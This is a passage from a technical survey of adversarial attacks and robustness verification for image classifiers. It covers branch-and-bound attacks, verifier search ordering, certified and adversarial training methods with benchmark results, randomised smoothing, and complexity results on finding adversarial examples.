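A verifier's bounds can also make an attack stronger. If each ReLU is fixed as on or off, a linear program can find the lowest margin exactly, but there are far too many on/off patterns to try them all. The branch-and-bound attack of Zhang and colleagues uses bounds and the results of failed attacks to choose which patterns to try.

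The attack begins with PGD from varied starting points and keeps the inputs whose margins are positive but closest to zero. These near misses form a pool, and the attack combines three kinds of search:

- **Beam search** splits on several ReLUs at once, computes a lower bound for every resulting piece on a GPU, and discards the pieces with positive bounds. It samples from the rest, favouring those with very negative bounds. With the default setting, a piece with a bound of −20 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first as one with a bound of −10.
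- **Diving** fixes the ReLUs on which most of the near misses agree. If the threshold is 90% and a ReLU is on for nine out of ten near misses, the attack assumes that it is on. A mixed-integer solver then searches the much smaller problem that remains.
- **Local search** starts from one near miss and keeps most of its pattern. It frees the ReLUs on which the pool disagrees, such as one that is on for six near misses out of ten, and asks the solver for the best setting of those.

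Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on images that two versions of PGD (each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts) and AutoAttack had failed to break. α,β-CROWN had also failed to prove these images robust. The table shows how many of them the new attack broke, compared with a mixed-integer solver working on the whole problem. Each method had up to an hour per image, and the brackets give its average time on the images it finished.

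| Network | Undecided images | Broken by solver | Broken by new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST 2 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 4 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |
| Total | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

The new attack found adversarial examples for 88 images on which PGD and AutoAttack had failed. Square Attack, with more steps than usual, broke 7 of the 3,200 images, and FAB broke none. But the new attack still left 97% of the images undecided. On the first MNIST network, it narrowed the range for true robust accuracy from 81.71–82.18% to 81.71–81.98%. On the last CIFAR-10 network, the range was still 9.00–20.81%.

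Information from a failed attack can still lead to a counterexample. On the second MNIST network, beam search broke 4 images when it chose pieces at random and 6 when it used the verifier's bounds to choose them. Adding local search around near misses raised this to 31.

Beam search discards pieces that it has not proved safe, so this attack's failure still doesn't prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that revisiting the discarded pieces would make the search complete, but would usually take an impractical amount of computation. They recommend the attack only for images that faster methods leave undecided, and they have integrated it into α,β-CROWN.

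### Which wrong class to check first

A verifier that treats the nine wrong classes of a ten-class classifier as separate problems can choose the order in which it checks them. Suppose the correct class is "cat" and only "dog" can overtake it. If showing this takes 5 seconds and ruling out each of the other classes takes 100, the verifier finishes in 5 seconds when it checks "dog" first and in 805 seconds when it checks "dog" last.

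Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, check the most vulnerable class first. They found that the class with the second-highest score on the original image isn't always the easiest to reach, so they rank the classes by "label affinity", a relative estimate of how likely each wrong class is to overtake the correct one. They compute it by symbolic interval propagation, which carries expressions in the input values through the network and so accounts for the whole permitted region.

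The idea works with any verifier that can check one class at a time. Guo and colleagues added it to four tools (MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ and DeepPoly) and tested them on eight benchmark datasets. The largest speed-up was 218-fold, at perturbation limits they describe as reasonable. A speed-up this large depends on finding a violation before the slow proofs begin.

If "dog" could not overtake "cat" either, the verifier would need all nine proofs in any order, which would take about 900 seconds. Reordering the classes doesn't change what the underlying verifier can prove, so the result is as sound and complete as before.

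### Which piece to explore first

The same reasoning applies to the pieces that branch and bound creates. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, a verifier that first explores the pieces most likely to contain a counterexample. If a piece has a negative bound p and its candidate counterexample is spurious, its score is

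λ · d/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where d is the number of splits that led to the piece, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p_min is the most negative bound. A very negative bound suggests that the network may really violate the property there. Depth also counts, because each split removes some approximation error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation. ABONN uses λ = 0.5.

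If K is 512 and p_min is −2.5, a piece with a bound of −2 after four splits scores 0.404, while one with a bound of −1.8 after eight splits scores 0.368. Depth contributes less than 0.01 to either score, so in a shallow tree the score depends almost entirely on the bound.

The scores are only estimates, so ABONN also gives some time to neglected parts of the tree. It borrows a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. At each fork, it chooses the branch with the larger value of

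R + 0.2 · √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the best score in that branch, n is the number of pieces explored there, and N is the number explored below the fork, counting the fork itself. If one branch has R = 0.40 and 15 explored pieces, and the other has R = 0.35 and 5, then N is 21 and the values are 0.53 and 0.57. ABONN takes the second branch although its best score is lower.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which uses the same score with different rules for choosing a branch. Its greedy version always follows the branch with the higher score. The other version imitates simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random moves at first and fewer later. If two branches score 0.40 and 0.35, this version initially takes the lower-scoring one about 48% of the time.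 That share falls to 18% after 300 rounds and almost zero after 500.

The two papers tested their verifiers on different sets of local robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Each baseline uses the same bounds and rule for splitting ReLUs, but explores pieces in the order they were created. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved.

| Verifier | ABONN test, MNIST (216) | ABONN test, CIFAR-10 (336) | Oliva test, MNIST (178) | Oliva test, CIFAR-10 (512) |
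|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 154 | 76 | 161 | 115 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 110 | 131 | 176 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 153 | 190 |
| ABONN | 149 | 248 | – | – |
| Oliva, greedy | – | – | 162 | 377 |
| Oliva, annealing | – | – | 152 | 358 |

The new order made little difference on MNIST but more than tripled the number of problems solved on CIFAR-10. ABONN's largest speed-up over the baseline was 15.2-fold on MNIST and 24.7-fold on CIFAR-10. Greedy Oliva's largest speed-up was 81-fold, but its median across all problems was 2.2-fold, and it took about 50 times as long as the baseline on one MNIST problem.

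These gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. According to the 2022 paper on the branch-and-bound attack, verifiers usually explore the piece with the worst bound first. Greedy Oliva does nearly the same unless the tree is deep. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is against an established tool, but that tool gets much of its speed from GPUs, and both papers list only an eight-core processor as their hardware.

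Oliva's annealing version also outperformed ABONN on the slower of 34 problems with known violations. On one of them, ABONN found no counterexample even after the time limit, while repeated runs of Oliva found one. Because this version makes random choices, another run can succeed where an earlier one failed, as with random restarts in PGD. But the repeated runs used more computation than ABONN's single run, which gave Oliva an advantage in the comparison.

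### When the property holds

If a property is false, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so checking the pieces in a good order may avoid nearly all of the search. If the property is true, the verifier must prove it on every piece, whatever the order. When the rule for splitting a piece depends only on that piece, every order also produces the same set of pieces and takes the same total work.

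The results mostly fit this account. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues report that Oliva's median speed-up on violated properties was about 2.5-fold on one CIFAR-10 network and 3-fold on another. On properties that held, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, because choosing a piece takes far less time than computing its bounds.

ABONN shows the same pattern on the smaller MNIST network, where it was better at finding counterexamples but no faster at completing proofs. But on one CIFAR-10 network, it was also faster when the property held. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the new exploration order led the splitting rule to choose better ReLUs, but they leave this for future work. This explanation works only if the rule's choices depend on the order of exploration.

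### Which part of the approximation to refine

To speed up proofs, a verifier has to reduce the number of pieces, and spurious counterexamples can help with that too. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a general method from software verification, the verifier tries to prove the property on a simplified version of the system. If it gets a spurious counterexample, it adds detail where the simplification caused the error and tries again. For neural networks, some tools simplify by grouping neurons and use the spurious counterexample to decide which part of the network to restore.

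CLEVEREST, a verifier from 2022, uses adversarial attacks to speed up this loop. A successful attack can help because it finds a real counterexample, which makes further refinement unnecessary. It is less obvious how the verifier can use a failed attack.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that an attack that finds no violation gives the verifier no useful information, because the input it returns satisfies the property and so can't show which part of the approximation is too loose. The paper's verifier, DRG-BaB, instead uses the input that minimises the linear bound. Whenever the bound is negative, this input violates the property in the approximation. The signs of the bound's coefficients determine the input, and the verifier has already computed them, so finding it takes almost no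 extra work.

DRG-BaB first runs the real network on this input. If the property holds there, the input is a spurious counterexample, and the verifier measures how far each ReLU's upper line lies above the ReLU's output there. Suppose one ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at the spurious counterexample, while another's ranges from −4 to 4 and is 0 there. The upper line is too high by 1 for the first ReLU and by 2 for the second. If both affect the margin equally, DRG-BaB splits the second, whereas a rule based on range width would split the first.

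The score for each ReLU is this gap multiplied by the size of the ReLU's coefficient in the bound. DRG-BaB counts only ReLUs with negative coefficients, for which the bound uses the upper line. α,β-CROWN can improve a lower line by adjusting its slope, but only a split can tighten the upper line. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ignoring the lower lines cut the average number of splits by 83% to 99% for problems that both versions solved.

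Li, Song and Li added their rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with two existing rules, BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB tries several splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean time per problem in seconds, with the median in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 (8.1) | 7.1 (7.0) | 10.3 (10.3) |
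| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 (4.4) | 30.9 (3.0) | 19.6 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 (3.9) | 29.4 (3.6) | 26.1 (4.4) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.5 (0.6) | 9.6 (0.6) | 8.4 (0.7) |

DRG-BaB had the lowest median time on the three CIFAR-10 networks. It had the lowest mean time only on the Deep network, where it averaged 8 splits and BaBSR averaged 1,699. FSB had the lowest mean on the other three networks. On the Wide network, a few problems with very large search trees made DRG-BaB's mean worse than BaBSR's. The new rule therefore works well on typical problems but can be very slow on hard ones.

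These results support using the bound's minimiser, but they don't test the objection to attacks, because Li, Song and Li never tried the score with an input from a failed attack. They did measure the gaps at the centre of the region, which need not violate the property even in the approximation. This took 11 splits on average on the Deep network, compared with 8 for the minimiser, and about 80,000 on the Wide network, compared with 53,000. A violating input therefore worked better on both networks, but the score was still useful without one.

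The evidence for learning from failed attacks comes from the branch-and-bound attack, where near misses helped find counterexamples that PGD had missed. This doesn't show that near misses would help a verifier finish a proof sooner. Testing that would require computing DRG-BaB's score at near misses and comparing the number of splits.

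## How are fast attacks used to train classifiers that can be verified?

A better search inside the verifier helps only if a proof is feasible, and for many accurate networks it isn't. The alternative is to train classifiers to be both robust and easy to bound. Most of the best methods for doing this run a fast attack on every training image.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, lowers the average of the worst loss within the perturbation limit:

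minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + r) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of images, PGD changes the pixels to raise the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

Nearly all the extra computation in training comes from the attack. With k attack steps, each weight update needs k gradients with respect to the images and one with respect to the weights, so training takes about k + 1 times as many gradient computations as usual. Thirty passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images normally take 1.5 million per-image gradient computations, and ten-step PGD raises the total to 16.5 million.

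An attack can miss the worst point, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the inner maximum. A low training loss may therefore mean that the network is robust, or only that this attack no longer works on it.

### Why robust networks can resist proof

A verifier may be unable to prove that an adversarially trained network is robust, even when the network withstands strong attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with ten-step PGD. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the network withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62% and zero.

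A small example shows how this can happen. For x from −1 to 1, take the margin

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x.

The two ReLU terms add up to x, so the margin is 0.2 everywhere. A network that always outputs 0.2 has the same margin and the same loss, so adversarial training does not favor it, but the longer formula is much harder to verify. Plain ranges give the longer formula a lower bound of 0.2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1.8, and the best linear bound is −0.3. One split at x = 0 is enough to verify this example, but a real network can have thousands of ReLUs that may be on or off.

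In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated how many ReLUs switch state near an image by running 50 noisy copies of it through each network. Fewer ReLUs switched after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and fewer still after training on a verifier's bounds. In one MNIST comparison, training on bounds left about a third as many as an improved form of adversarial training did.

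### One step instead of ten

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reduced the attack to a single gradient step, so each update needs two gradients. Plain FGSM training had failed before, but they used randomised FGSM with a step of 1.25ε, followed by projection. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws the starting point from a region twice as wide, takes a step of ε and skips the projection.

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) compared N-FGSM with PGD training on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs, with each network trained for the perturbation limit shown.

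| Attack used in training | Gradients per update | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 6 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the one-step method matches the accuracy of five-step PGD with a third of the gradients and is 2.4 points behind ten-step PGD. At 16/255, the 95% confidence interval extends 11.4 points either side of the average, which suggests that only some runs failed. At 24/255, almost none of the accuracy remains.

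### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy against PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy against FGSM rises quickly. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would think training was going well. When De Palma and colleagues trained a deeper network with plain FGSM, the collapse came about halfway through 30 epochs at 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255.

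The network learns a loss surface on which one large step jumps over misclassified inputs. In the earlier one-pixel example, the image is at 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Suppose the margin is now |x − 0.54| − 0.02, which is negative between 0.52 and 0.56. FGSM moves the image to 0.6, where the margin is 0.04, higher than the 0.02 at the original image. The network then trains on an easier input than the original, and nothing corrects the errors between 0.52 and 0.56.

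*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a training input an "abnormal adversarial example" if the attack lowers its loss instead of raising it. A few of these examples appear before the collapse known as catastrophic overfitting, when the classifier is only slightly distorted, and penalising them can prevent the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that controls a network's answer. On this account, the network comes to rely on patterns in the attack's perturbation instead of the content of the picture.

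The random start helps because the attack no longer lands in the same place every time. In the one-pixel case, a start between 0.4 and 0.435 followed by a step of 0.125 ends among the adversarial examples. About one start in six falls in this range, which is often enough for training to correct the dip over many epochs. But noise is no longer enough when the limit is large, as the table shows.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed a more direct remedy, GradAlign, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. It compares the loss gradient g at the image with the gradient at a random point x + η in the permitted region, and adds to the training loss a multiple of

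1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so the penalty is zero for a linear function, on which FGSM is exact. In the one-pixel case, the gradients at 0.5 and 0.58 point in opposite directions, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 2. GradAlign takes more computation than adding noise because adjusting the weights to reduce this penalty requires differentiating a gradient. ELLE, a more recent method, also encourages local linearity, but it evaluates the loss at two random points and a third point on the line between them.

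### Training on the verifier's bounds

These repairs make a fast attack more reliable during training, but they don't prove that the network is robust. Certified training replaces the attack's lower bound on the inner maximum, the worst loss, with an upper bound from an incomplete verifier. Most methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives each value in the network a range and carries these ranges forward through the layers.

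If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths d, and the layer computes Wz + b, the outputs have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|d,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU applies to each end of a range separately. Mao and colleagues give the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y is never negative. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

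At the end, IBP gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each wrong class. Using these bounds in place of the real leads in the cross-entropy formula produces the IBP loss, and

attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

Lowering the IBP loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the worst case, and the network becomes easy to verify with the same bounds.

The ceiling can be far too high, however, because IBP treats the values in a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer computes a + b and a − b, IBP gives both a range from −4 to 4, although they equal 2x₁ and 2x₂ and so stay between −2 and 2. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten pairs the ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

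Training on the IBP loss penalises a network for the exaggeration in IBP's bounds as well as for real weaknesses. Training therefore shrinks weights, avoids cancellations and switches ReLUs off, all of which restrict what the network can compute. In the CTBench comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP for perturbations of up to 2/255 labels 67.49% of unaltered images correctly, whereas the same architecture reaches 91.27% with ordinary training.

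Training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks than training with looser ones. Mao and colleagues report that researchers attribute this to a loss that is less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, and so harder to optimise. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses interval bound propagation (IBP) for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output.

### Attacks inside the bounds

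Since the attack loss is too low and the IBP loss too high, several methods aim for something in between.

COLT, from Balunović and Vechev (2020), attacks the network at an intermediate layer. It computes a convex region containing everything the early layers can output for the permitted images, then searches that region for the point that most increases the loss of the remaining layers. This point may not correspond to any real image, like a verifier's spurious counterexample, so training against it removes weaknesses in the approximation as well as in the network. COLT trains the network layer by layer, freezing the early layers as it goes. TAPS splits the network similarly, using IBP for the first part and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel.

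SABR keeps IBP for the whole network but applies it to a much smaller box:

1. PGD finds an input with a high loss.
2. SABR places a box of half-width λε around it, moving the centre inwards if the box would otherwise stick out of the permitted region.
3. IBP computes the loss over this box, and the optimiser lowers it.

For a pixel at 0.5 with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, PGD might move the value to 0.6. The centre of the box then moves back to 0.58, so the box covers 0.56 to 0.6 instead of 0.4 to 0.6. Smaller ranges mean less exaggeration, which leaves the network freer to fit the data. But the box omits most of the permitted region, so a low SABR loss does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier must check the entire region after training to prove that.

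It is also possible to compute both losses and mix them. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced MTL-IBP, which minimises

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP training. Raising α makes the network easier to verify but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Even a small α can have a large effect. For example, if the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20, α = 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.495 + 0.2 = 0.695. Two related methods are CC-IBP, which mixes the leads over each wrong class before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which raises the two losses to the powers 1 − α and α and multiplies them.

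The attack in these mixtures can require very little computation. The MTL-IBP experiments mostly used a single attack step, and using a more effective one-step attack changed the results little. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because certified training leaves fewer ReLUs that switch between active and inactive within the permitted region, which makes the loss surface easier for an attack to search.

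### What the methods achieve

CTBench trains the methods on the same seven-layer architecture and tunes each one systematically. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10. "Clean" is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified | Attacked | Clean, 8/255 | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
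| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

The zeros for PGD come from only ten images, but De Palma's larger sample is consistent with them. The true robust accuracy of the PGD network at 2/255 could be anywhere from about zero to 72%. For the IBP network, it is known to within 0.11 percentage points, and for MTL-IBP to within 3.28.

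Adding an attack to the bounds helped most at the smaller perturbation limit, where MTL-IBP beat IBP by 11 points in accuracy on unaltered images and 8 points in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gained nearly 6 points on unaltered images and almost nothing in certified accuracy. At that limit, the certified networks were about as accurate under attack as the PGD-trained network, but the improved adversarial training in the same benchmark reached 42.48%.

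Part of the advantage of the newer methods comes from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP 300 training runs each per perturbation limit and looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At a limit of 2/255, CROWN-IBP rose to 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, much closer to its successors. One SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified, and an MTL-IBP network reached 79.87% and 64.54%. At 8/255, plain IBP achieved 35.35% certified accuracy, as high as any result in the table. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large limits has stalled.

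They also warn that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, as CTBench did and as they themselves did for comparability. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. The published accuracies therefore somewhat overestimate accuracy on new images, but each certificate is still valid for the image it covers.

De Palma used the PGD-trained networks described earlier, which are hard to verify, as teachers for networks that are easier to verify. The student trains with CC-IBP and a penalty that keeps its features (the values just before the last layer) close to the teacher's. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved. Teachers trained on unaltered images gave worse results, so the robustness of the teacher's features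 seems to matter even when it can't be certified.

### Using bounds to prevent overfitting to an attack

Bounds can, in turn, make single-step adversarial training more reliable. De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained with more PGD steps had lower IBP losses, even though their training did not use IBP. They therefore tested whether lowering the IBP loss directly would prevent catastrophic overfitting.

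MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a new method called ForwAbs all kept the deeper CIFAR-10 network robust to multi-step attacks at 8/255 and 24/255, where plain FGSM training had failed. ForwAbs, the simplest of the three, replaces every weight with its absolute value, removes the ReLUs, and passes the width of the permitted region through the resulting network. The sum of the outputs is an upper limit on how far the IBP ranges can spread, and ForwAbs adds a multiple of it to the attack loss. This takes one extra forward pass instead of two.

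The attack and IBP losses are hard to balance in deep networks because the IBP loss can be enormous. At the start of training, the deeper network's IBP loss was more than ten billion times that of the shallow ones. With an attack loss of 0.5, an IBP loss of ten billion and α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 100 million. If α is small enough to avoid this, the IBP term has almost no influence once it has fallen. Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 gives about 5.4 for the same two losses, so it can keep reducing the bounds without overwhelming the attack term.

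With N-FGSM as the attack, all three methods beat five-step PGD training at 24/255 on this network and took less time to train. But settings chosen for 24/255 greatly reduced accuracy at 12/255. On CIFAR-100, the methods prevented the collapse but did not match PGD training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding the MTL-IBP term caused a collapse at 12/255.

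On the seven-layer network from the earlier comparison, IBP training without any attack reached 16.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255, compared with 15.1% for training with ten-step PGD. At 8/255, IBP training reached only 29.4%, compared with 40.1% for PGD. Its lead at 24/255 is not very impressive, because a classifier that always gives the same label would score 10% at any limit.

### Larger certificates from randomised smoothing

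Interval bounds suit the L∞ norm, but randomised smoothing is often more practical for certifying robustness within L2 limits. The certified radius grows as the classifier gives the winning label to a larger share of the noisy copies. In the earlier example, changing the top two shares from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.05 would raise the radius from 0.64 to 0.82. Training can therefore increase the certified radius by getting the classifier to label more noisy copies correctly.

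SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), does this with an attack on the averaged classifier. If p(z) is the probability that the network gives the correct class at z, and δ₁ to δₙ are random noise, the attack looks for a change r within the L2 limit that raises

−log( [p(x + r + δ₁) + … + p(x + r + δₙ)] / n ).

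The optimiser then trains the network on noisy copies of the attacked image.

The attack has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. For example, one change might leave three noisy copies with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 for the correct class, while another leaves all three at 0.5. Averaging the three losses favours the first change (1.61 against 0.69) because one copy is badly wrong, even though the other two would outvote it. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.60 and 0.50, so SmoothAdv selects the second change, which brings the vote close to a tie.

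Each attack step needs a gradient for every noisy copy, so with four copies and ten steps, the attack computes 40 gradients per image before the weights change. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained this way had larger certified radii than networks trained on noise alone. The certificate comes from fresh noise samples after training and doesn't use the attack, so a weak attack can make the certified radius smaller but cannot make it false.

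## Can a failed attack serve as evidence of robustness?

For many accurate networks, no verifier can certify robustness, so a failed attack may be the only evidence available. The value of that evidence depends on how often the attack misses adversarial examples. Under a standard assumption in computer science, every fast attack misses some.

### Why no fast attack can always succeed

Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an image is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution is an altered image, which one forward pass can check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in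 NP. P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, would then equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into an attack on a classifier. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example, setting a to true and b and c to false satisfies both "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or not c". Here is a slightly simplified version of the conversion.

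1. Make an image with one pixel per variable. Set every pixel to 0.5 and ε to 0.5, so that each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Read a pixel above 0.5 as true and any other as false. Two ReLUs do this through the function step(z) = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ, where z is the pixel value minus 0.5 and μ is the smallest difference between two pixel values. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false.
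3. Evaluate the formula with the same function. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a or b or c" is step(a + b + c), and "a and b" is step(a + b − 1).
4. Return class 1 if the formula is true and the image differs from the original, and class 0 otherwise.

The original image gets class 0, so an adversarial example is any other image that encodes a satisfying assignment, such as (1, 0, 0) in the small example. A fast attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and P would equal NP.

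Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, some robust classifiers have no proof of robustness that anyone could find or even check quickly.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, and Marro and Lombardi built theirs without considering whether training would produce them. A network made of step functions is flat almost everywhere, which is about the worst case for a gradient attack. Trained networks may be much easier, and a fast attack could still find nearly all of their adversarial examples. The theorem also describes how attack time grows with network size, not how long an attack on a particular network takes. For some restricted classifiers, the problem is easy even in the worst case. For classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial to decide the class, Marro and Lombardi cite a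 fast algorithm that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example.

Marro and Lombardi also proved that robust training is harder than attacking, if a widely believed conjecture holds. Attacking means determining whether any permitted input changes the label, while robust training means determining whether some choice of weights keeps the label the same for every permitted input. Even for a single image, the training problem is complete for Σ2P, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. They offer this as a reason why attackers keep breaking new defences.

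That explanation is less precise than the theorem. If training could choose any weights, the problem would be trivial, because setting the last layer's weights to zero gives a classifier that always returns the same label. The proof rules this out by allowing only certain settings, which are zeros and ones in its construction. Real training is also restricted, because the network must be accurate, but the defences that failed had more specific faults, such as masked gradients.

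### Attacking every input before trusting it

Counter-Attack, a defence proposed by Marro and Lombardi, runs when the classifier is used rather than during training. The system attacks each incoming image. If the attack finds an input within ε of the image that the classifier labels differently, the system flags the image and either rejects it or passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label.

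With an exact attack, this check blocks every adversarial example within ε. Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′, at most ε away, and the classifier labels the two differently. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label. The attack on x′ must therefore succeed, and the system flags x′ without needing the original image.

Suppose a classifier for one-pixel images changes its label at a pixel value of 0.5, and ε = 0.1. An attacker who moves the pixel from 0.45 to 0.52 changes the label, but the check finds the boundary 0.02 away, which is within ε. To get past the check, the attacker has to move the pixel beyond 0.6, a change of more than 0.15.

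A robustness guarantee in one norm also holds in other norms, but with a different limit. A guarantee for L∞ changes up to ε also rules out adversarial examples within L2 distance ε, because no single value can change by more than the L2 length of the whole change. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a guarantee for L2 changes up to 1 covers L∞ changes only up to 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

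The drawback is that the system also rejects unaltered images. In the one-pixel example, it would flag the original image at 0.45. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in the CTBench comparison, a check as strong as the benchmark's attack would flag at least 42% of ordinary test images at 8/255. On an undefended network, it would flag nearly every image. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training.

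An attacker with a larger limit than ε can still succeed, but the search is harder because the altered image must have a wrong label and every input within ε of it must share that label. Deciding whether such an image exists is Σ2P-complete, while the defender's check takes only one NP-complete search, so the defender has the easier problem. But this is again a worst-case result, and Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy when the attacker's limit is much larger than ε. At the extreme, the attacker can submit an ordinary photograph of something else. The defender's check is also still too slow for most uses, as the exact solver's time-outs on the small UG100 networks showed.

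### What a heuristic check loses

A fast attack makes checking local robustness practical, but an image that passes may still be adversarial. If the attack succeeds, the classifier isn't locally robust at that image, so every flag is justified. A sound lower bound from an incomplete verifier errs in the other direction. It never passes an image that it should have flagged, but it may flag many robust ones. Using both methods still leaves some images undecided, namely those where the attack fails and the bound can't prove robustness.

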